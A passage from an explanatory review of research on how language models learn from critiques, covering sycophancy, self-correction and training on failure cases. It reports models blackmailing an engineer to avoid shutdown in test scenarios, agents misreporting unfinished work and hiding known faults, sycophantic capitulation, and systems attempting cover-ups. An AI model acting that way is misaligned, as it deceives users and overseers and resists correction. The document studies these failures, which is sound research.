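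In one of their examples, training helped the model correct an underlying error. The problem was to find how the solution of an equation behaves at large distances, and the untrained model assumed that it shrinks to zero. The teacher identified that assumption as the likely mistake, but the model defended it and repeated its answer. After another critique, it gave the same answer without any working. The trained model started with the same wrong answer. After similar criticism, it dropped the assumption, tried a solution that settles at a different value, and got the right answer on its third attempt.

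The improvement carried over to tasks outside mathematics. With a teacher's help, the trained model scored 23.6% on ARC-AGI puzzles, up from 20.5%, 37.0% on competitive programming, up from 33.3%, and 56% on language puzzles, up from 42%. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers barely changed scores on these tasks. So the model had learned something general about using criticism, although more than half of the average gain came from the language puzzles.

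These scores still measure right answers, not diagnosis. Klissarov and colleagues also trained the model to predict the teacher's critiques without seeing the solution. The model could then criticise and revise its own answers, and it did better than it had with a real teacher. This is promising because predicting critiques well requires recognising what is wrong with an answer, but the result doesn't show how often the model's critiques identified the true error.

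Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, used the same idea for a different purpose. They wanted the model to learn from critiques during training and then give a better first answer without any. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts didn't achieve this. On a logic puzzle about who is lying, Llama 3.1 8B got 35.2% of first answers right after such training, compared with 37.3% after practising single answers. When it also learned to predict the critiques, it got 88.0% right. On the MATH problems, learning to predict critiques improved on single-answer training by only about four points, from 52.6% to 56.7%.

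That experiment aimed to improve first answers, whereas in SCoRe, models improved their first answers instead of learning to correct them. Both goals are reasonable, but a high score for first answers shows little about how a model would handle a complaint. Results reported as a single final score have the same problem. *S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) raised a model's mathematics accuracy from 51.0% to 81.6% by training it to check and correct its work, but that figure alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from better corrections rather than better first attempts.

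### Training on test results

Programming allows a finer analysis because a failed test gives the model specific information. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which the model writes a program and reads the resulting error message. The model then recalculates how probable each piece of that program is given the message, without writing a new program. Training makes the model less likely to produce the pieces whose probability fell.

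In one example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to n, then adds that n shouldn't be included. The model's probabilities change mainly where the code sets the end of the range, which is where the mistake is, although the model wasn't given that location. This is direct evidence that a model can locate a simple fault, and the training depends on this ability. Qwen3-8B trained this way scored 48.8% on a set of programming problems, compared with 41.2% with ordinary reinforcement learning. Very small models gained little, perhaps because they were worse at finding the fault.

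Hübotter and colleagues also had the model write a new program with its old one in view. This raised the share of new programs that produced exactly the same test output as the old one from 10.1% to 30.0%. Training with the old program in view also gave a lower final accuracy, 44.5% instead of 48.3%. Earlier text can therefore affect what a model learns as well as what it writes in a single conversation.

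A few studies report first answers and recoveries separately. In *Let Execution Do the Teaching*, Mishra, Srinivasa and colleagues (2026) trained the model GLM-4.7-Flash on C++ programming. They tested it on 26 tasks, then ran a second round after showing it the failed tests.

| Model | Solved in first round | Share of failures repaired in second round |
|---|---|---|
| GLM, untrained | 1.9% | 15.7% |
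| GLM after supervised fine-tuning | 36.5% | 15.2% |
| GLM after further reinforcement learning | 45.2% | 29.8% |
| Luna, another model | 24.0% | 53.2% |

Supervised fine-tuning greatly improved the first programs but did not change the repair rate. Reinforcement learning then nearly doubled the repair rate, but Luna, which solved far fewer tasks at first, was still much better at using the test results. These comparisons are rough because the models received different instructions, the training included six of the test tasks, and Mishra and colleagues selected the best four runs for the strongest version of GLM. The tasks that a better model still fails are also harder, which makes its repair rate look worse.

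In *ExecCritic* (2026), training raised the share of software problems that an agent solved on its first attempt from 61.2% to 68.3%. Feedback from tests then added 2.9 points for the untrained agent and 4.3 for the trained one. The trained agent had fewer failures left to repair, and it repaired about 14% of them, compared with 7% for the untrained agent. With ideal feedback, the trained agent repaired about 29% and reached 77.6%, so the quality of the tests also limited its results.

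*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures diagnosis most directly. Before training, the coding agent left the code unchanged 78 to 85% of the time when it reviewed its own repairs. It also tended to look for the fault in the same place on every attempt. Supervised fine-tuning on varied repairs raised the average number of different places it tried from 1.41 to 1.98 per problem, which shows a wider search but not necessarily a more accurate one.

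They then used reinforcement learning to reward the agent for writing correct repairs and tests that reject incorrect ones. To write such a test, the agent has to work out what the program should do and how a plausible repair could still be wrong. The share of problems it solved on its first attempt rose from 35.2% to 43.0%, and the share of incorrect repairs its tests rejected rose from 73.0% to 87.4%. The tests also accepted more of the correct repairs, so the agent hadn't just become stricter.

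When Mohsin and colleagues rewarded only correct repairs, the agent's tests improved about a third as much as when they rewarded diagnosis itself. Training on final results can therefore improve diagnosis somewhat. Even with rewards for diagnosis, only 41.7% of the repairs that the agent's tests accepted were correct, up from 26.8% before any training.

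## What models learn when developers train them on feedback

Programs can check revised calculations but cannot reliably check revised essays or advice, so for these developers rely on the judgements of people, or of models that imitate people's judgements. Two claims about this training could help explain why chatbots make minimal corrections. One is that it rewards answers that satisfy the critic, whether or not they are right. The other is that training on criticised answers fixes the errors in those cases but not their underlying cause.

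### Answers that please the critic

Researchers call it sycophancy when a model agrees with users or pleases them at the expense of accuracy. The usual explanation is preference training. Suppose a user wrongly says that the first of the three prices should be 90. One reply apologises and changes the figure to 90, while another politely explains why the answer is 96. A rater who doesn't do the sum may prefer the apology, and training on many such choices would make the model more likely to agree.

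*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early evidence for this. Perez and colleagues showed that chatbots echo the views their users state. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues found that sycophancy was widespread in commercial assistants and that people often prefer well-written sycophantic answers. They found the same preference in preference models, which developers train to predict people's ratings. A bias in the ratings can therefore reach the chatbot, but these findings don't show how much of a finished chatbot's sycophancy comes from it.

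The best-known case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. According to RLHF Book's *An Introduction to Character Training*, OpenAI tuned the update on users' thumbs-up ratings, and the model began to flatter everything and encourage bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days. Its internal tests and trials on live users had not caught the problem. The episode shows that rewarding approval can make a model much more sycophantic, but it involved only one update, and the complaints were about flattery rather than poor corrections.

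### Where in training sycophancy appears

Yang and colleagues point out that researchers had often repeated the preference explanation without testing it against earlier stages of training. They tested it on three small open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage. In one of their tests, SycEval, a model answers mathematical and medical questions, and then GPT-5.5 falsely objects to its answers in four increasingly forceful ways, ending with a citation. The table shows how often the models gave up a right answer for a wrong one.

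| Model | After pre-training | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

All three models performed worst right after pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text. Preference training then lowered the rate in two of them. In SmolLM3, an extra stage after pre-training cut the rate to 24.5%, but supervised fine-tuning then more than doubled it.

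The other two tests measured agreement with users' opinions and flattery in personal advice. Across all nine combinations of model and test, preference training raised sycophancy in four, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues suggest that the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning matter more, partly because there were 7 to 43 times as many of them as there were preference training examples. The researchers also scored the training data using a pattern in the models' activations that goes with sycophantic answers. The four highest-scoring datasets for each model came from supervised fine-tuning.

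This is good evidence that preference training isn't the only cause, but human preferences could still contribute. Larger models that had been through preference training wrote many of the example answers, so a small model could pick up the bias by copying those answers. In the preference data, the chosen answers also scored higher for sycophancy than the rejected ones in all three cases.

One of the headline comparisons also understates the importance of the later stages. On the opinion test, OLMo 3 scored 79.6% after supervised fine-tuning, which is 85% of its final score of 93.5%. But a model with no bias would score 50%, and counting only the part above 50%, OLMo 3 had reached 68% of its final level. Most of the later rise came from reinforcement learning on answers that a program could check, which did not depend on a rater's approval.

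### What a false complaint does

Newer experiments test the parts of a complaint separately. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) ran about 760,000 short tests on eleven frontier models. Each test gave a model a question, an answer it was committed to and one scripted line from a user. A matching test left out the user's line, because a model may change its answer even without a complaint.

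Huang and Zhang argue that the usual measure, the share of answers a model changes, mixes good changes with bad ones. Suppose two models each start with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, and each changes 25 after a complaint. A model that corrects 20 wrong answers and spoils 5 right ones ends with 85 right answers, while one that corrects 5 and spoils 20 ends with 55. In the real tests, one model reworked the problem and corrected itself, while another dropped right answers without showing any working.

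The wording of the complaint mattered too. Some complaints asserted the opposite answer and others only challenged the model's answer. How models ranked in holding firm against one kind was almost unrelated to how they ranked against the other, so a model that holds firm against "No, it's 90" may give way to "Are you sure?" Models changed their answers several times as often when they were nearly undecided, but they also gave way when they had been certain.

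*Not One Belief* (2026) finds that on short factual questions, the answer a user proposes influences models far more than the user's disagreement does. Challenges that proposed no answer made models abandon right answers but didn't correct wrong ones. Asking the question again didn't correct wrong answers either.

*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) tested three models on multiple-choice questions that they answered correctly even with the options reordered. All three changed their answers more often when the user pressed a wrong opinion over several rounds. The measure counts a question if any one of the wrong opinions changes the answer, so it shows whether a user could change the model's answer but overstates how often a typical user would.

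Extended reasoning seems to help models keep right answers when users are wrong. In *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026), Doubao with reasoning switched on gave almost as many right answers after users stated false beliefs as before. Reasoning also made all three models in the study less likely to switch from a right answer to expressing uncertainty. An instruction not to be sycophantic raised Qwen's share of right answers by up to 7.2 points. But these users were always wrong, so the result doesn't show whether the same instruction would make Qwen dismiss a true complaint.

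### Why true complaints can fail where false ones succeed

A model that gives in too easily can still be hard to correct, because it can agree that it was wrong without finding the right answer. Suppose "Are you sure?" makes a model abandon 30% of its answers to four-option questions and choose at random among the other three options. It loses 30% of its right answers but corrects only 10% of its wrong ones. If it began with 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, it would lose 21 right answers and correct 3 wrong ones.

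A chatbot's habit of writing in whatever figure the user supplies can cause both failures. The chatbot will write 90 after the false complaint about the first price. After the true complaint, it will write 96, 200 and 50, agreeing with the user completely but still making a minimal correction.

Sycophancy can't explain every poor revision, though. Repeating a rejected answer doesn't please the user, and *Feedback Friction* found many such repeats. Karagila met both deference and resistance from ChatGPT, which accepted his hint that the proof was wrong but then resisted his arguments that its objections were mistaken.

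### Rewards for apparent success

A model can also learn to please whoever grades its work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt argues that developers have trained AI agents to look successful. His evidence comes mostly from using Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, which Anthropic has since replaced. He often gave them very difficult, hard-to-check tasks and let them run unsupervised for a long time. He expects the problems to be rarer in ordinary programming with a person closely involved.

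Several of his examples are minimal corrections. When he or a reviewing model pointed out that an experiment or dataset didn't do what he had asked for, the agent tended to keep it and make up a reason, such as calling it a control. The new label answered the complaint but didn't fix the experiment.

In another case, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program to "async" code, which lets a program do other work while it waits. The agent wrote async versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the agent described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When he asked whether it had really done the conversion, it said no. He then told it to remove the old versions, and it did only part of the job without mentioning the rest.

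Greenblatt also noticed that when a reviewing model flagged missing work, the agents often called it future work or cited time limits that didn't exist. They responded much better when a person merely hinted that something needed doing. This is hard to explain if the agents couldn't do the work, although the hints and the reviews may have differed in other ways.

Some of the agents could also identify faults that they hadn't reported. One built a set of questions that accidentally gave away part of their answers. It showed Greenblatt a neat sample when he asked to see some of the data and didn't mention a problem, but it named the fault at once when he asked whether there were any issues. It may have already detected the fault, or his question may have prompted it to look, as the word "Wait" did in Tsui's tests. Greenblatt says he can't tell how much of this is a matter of ability.

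He attributes these observations to reinforcement learning on hard-to-check tasks, which he says rewarded the appearance of success. Suppose an agent has a 40% chance of completing a difficult step, and a grader always notices a failed attempt but notices a missing step only 30% of the time. The agent would earn full marks 40% of the time by trying the step and 70% of the time by skipping it. Training would then favour skipping the step without mentioning it, even if nobody intended this.

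Greenblatt also suggests narrower causes. Penalties for long answers could teach an agent to stop early. Penalties for tampering with tests could make it less likely to change the old functions that the tests relied on. He says he is guessing in places, and his examples fit more than one cause. Testing his explanation would require training similar models with stricter and more lenient graders and comparing how they respond to criticism. When one agent told him it had been looking for an excuse to stop, he gave the statement little weight because a model may have little access to its own motives.

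Readers who replied to the post disagreed about the cause. One thought Greenblatt had been too cautious, since all of the behaviour could come from models trying as hard as they can to do what training would have rewarded. Another worried more about a lack of ability, because even a model that sincerely tries to solve a hard problem may produce solutions that only look good, both to people and to itself. Such a model might also make a minimal correction if it checks its revision and misses the remaining errors. A third connected the argument to invented facts, because further reinforcement learning seemed to reduce models' admissions of ignorance more than it reduced their wrong answers.

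Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, on tasks as hard for newer models as his were for the models he tested. He expected it to last longest in work where experts often disagree about quality.

### Training on the cases that failed

When developers discover a fault, they can train the model on similar cases. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Anthropic researchers Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far the effects of such training extend. Older Claude models had sometimes behaved badly in fictional test scenarios, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers wrote thousands of similar scenarios and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on responses in which the model behaved well. The table gives the model's average rate of misbehaviour across three tests, for blackmail, sabotaging research and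 framing someone for a crime.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 22% |
| Good behaviour in similar scenarios | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| The same, with more ethical reasoning in the responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

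The advice examples were quite unlike the tests, because the user faced the dilemma and the model only gave advice. Training on them matched the best result with a small fraction of the text. The researchers then ran an automated audit for a wider range of bad behaviour. The model trained on advice did best overall, while training on scenarios like the tests brought no comparable improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but still misbehaved more often than later models in unfamiliar situations.

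This supports the claim that training on criticised cases can fix those cases without fixing their cause. It also means the problem can remain even when the model scores low on the original test. But the table complicates the claim, because examples of good behaviour with little reasoning barely reduced misbehaviour even in the kind of case they covered. The advice examples worked partly because of how they were prepared, not only because they were different. In the last step, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. Without that step, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behaviour works better than showing the behaviour alone, though the rewriting may have improved the answers in other ways.

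They also suggest that Claude misbehaved because most of its earlier safety training consisted of ordinary chats. When it acted through software in an unfamiliar scenario, it may have fallen back on what it had learned from ordinary text, including stories about dangerous AIs. In one test, it misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs cut blackmail from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. Anthropic describes a related method, Model Spec Midtraining, which improves how later training generalises by first teaching a model the content of a document like the constitution.

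However, Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude and other AI systems have aimed cyberattacks at real people and systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey's team at Anthropic therefore sees a growing need to find the root causes of such behaviour. These incidents show that training hasn't removed every source of misbehaviour, but they don't show whether it fixed only the cases it covered.

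Other researchers have had more success with specific faults. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten faults, including sycophancy and deception. The best methods also worked on a test that the agents hadn't trained against, in audits over several turns, and on larger models. The agents tried to improve scores on several tests of each fault at once, which may have prevented fixes that worked on only one test. Because these methods were the best from a search, typical training on known failures might carry over less well.

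The difference matters to developers in practice. According to OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026), the company often turns a newly discovered fault into a fixed set of tests and tracks the scores from one model to the next. It found that models with better scores on one such test also tended to behave better in real use. But training on cases like those in a test makes its scores less informative, as the audits at Anthropic showed.

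### Corrections that spread too far

Training on feedback can also teach a model to apply a correction too widely. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) studied feedback such as "Don't use emojis when drafting emails to my boss." From one corrected email, a model could learn to leave emojis out of emails to that boss, out of all emails, or out of everything it writes, because the example is consistent with all three rules. The paper found that with existing methods, the better a model followed the feedback where it applied, the more its behaviour also changed where it didn't.

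Their own method, C3PO, tells the model where to stop. GPT-4 first writes requests to which the feedback applies, and others that look similar but to which it doesn't. If the feedback is to answer Python coding questions with code alone, for example, a request for a queue in Python is covered, but a question about whether Python or Julia is more popular isn't. The researchers add unrelated requests, such as a question about the Haitian revolution. The model then answers all of them, and revises its answers to the requests that the feedback covers. Training minimises

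L = L_DPO(covered) + λ₁ · L_SFT(unrelated) + λ₂ · L_SFT(similar)

The first term uses direct preference optimisation to make the revised answers more likely than the originals. The other two use supervised fine-tuning to keep the model's old answers to requests that the feedback doesn't cover, and λ₁ and λ₂ set their weights. Models trained with C3PO followed the feedback about as well as models given it in the prompt, and the method reduced the feedback's spread to other requests by 30%.

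This is an old result, and it mostly concerns style, which a model can easily change everywhere. Klissarov et al. and Song et al. trained models on written critiques in 2026 and measured whether the models got more answers right, but not whether corrections spread to places where they didn't belong. Still, the older result shows that training on feedback doesn't always fix only the criticised cases. How far a correction reaches depends on the fault and on the examples, including those that show where the correction shouldn't apply.

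### Changing the weights and revising an answer

A narrow fix in training and a minimal correction in a conversation are different processes, because training changes the model's weights and a complaint only adds to the context. Copying from an old answer can cause a minimal correction, but it can't explain why a model trained on blackmail scenarios still misbehaves in other situations. The likeness between the two is therefore not evidence of a shared cause.

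For the same reason, the success of training on ethical reasoning doesn't mean that asking a chatbot to explain its mistake will make its next revision more thorough. Training can affect how a model revises, as the collapse in the experiments behind SCoRe showed. But the training in *Teaching Claude Why* wasn't about revising answers, and the tests didn't measure revision.

The two processes overlap when developers train a model on its own revisions. In C3PO, the preferred answers were the model's revisions of its earlier answers, and Claude rewrote the advice examples for Kutasov and colleagues. If a model's revisions changed only the criticised detail, training on them could teach it to revise that way more often. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on minimal corrections and another on complete ones, then giving both the same complaint about a new answer.
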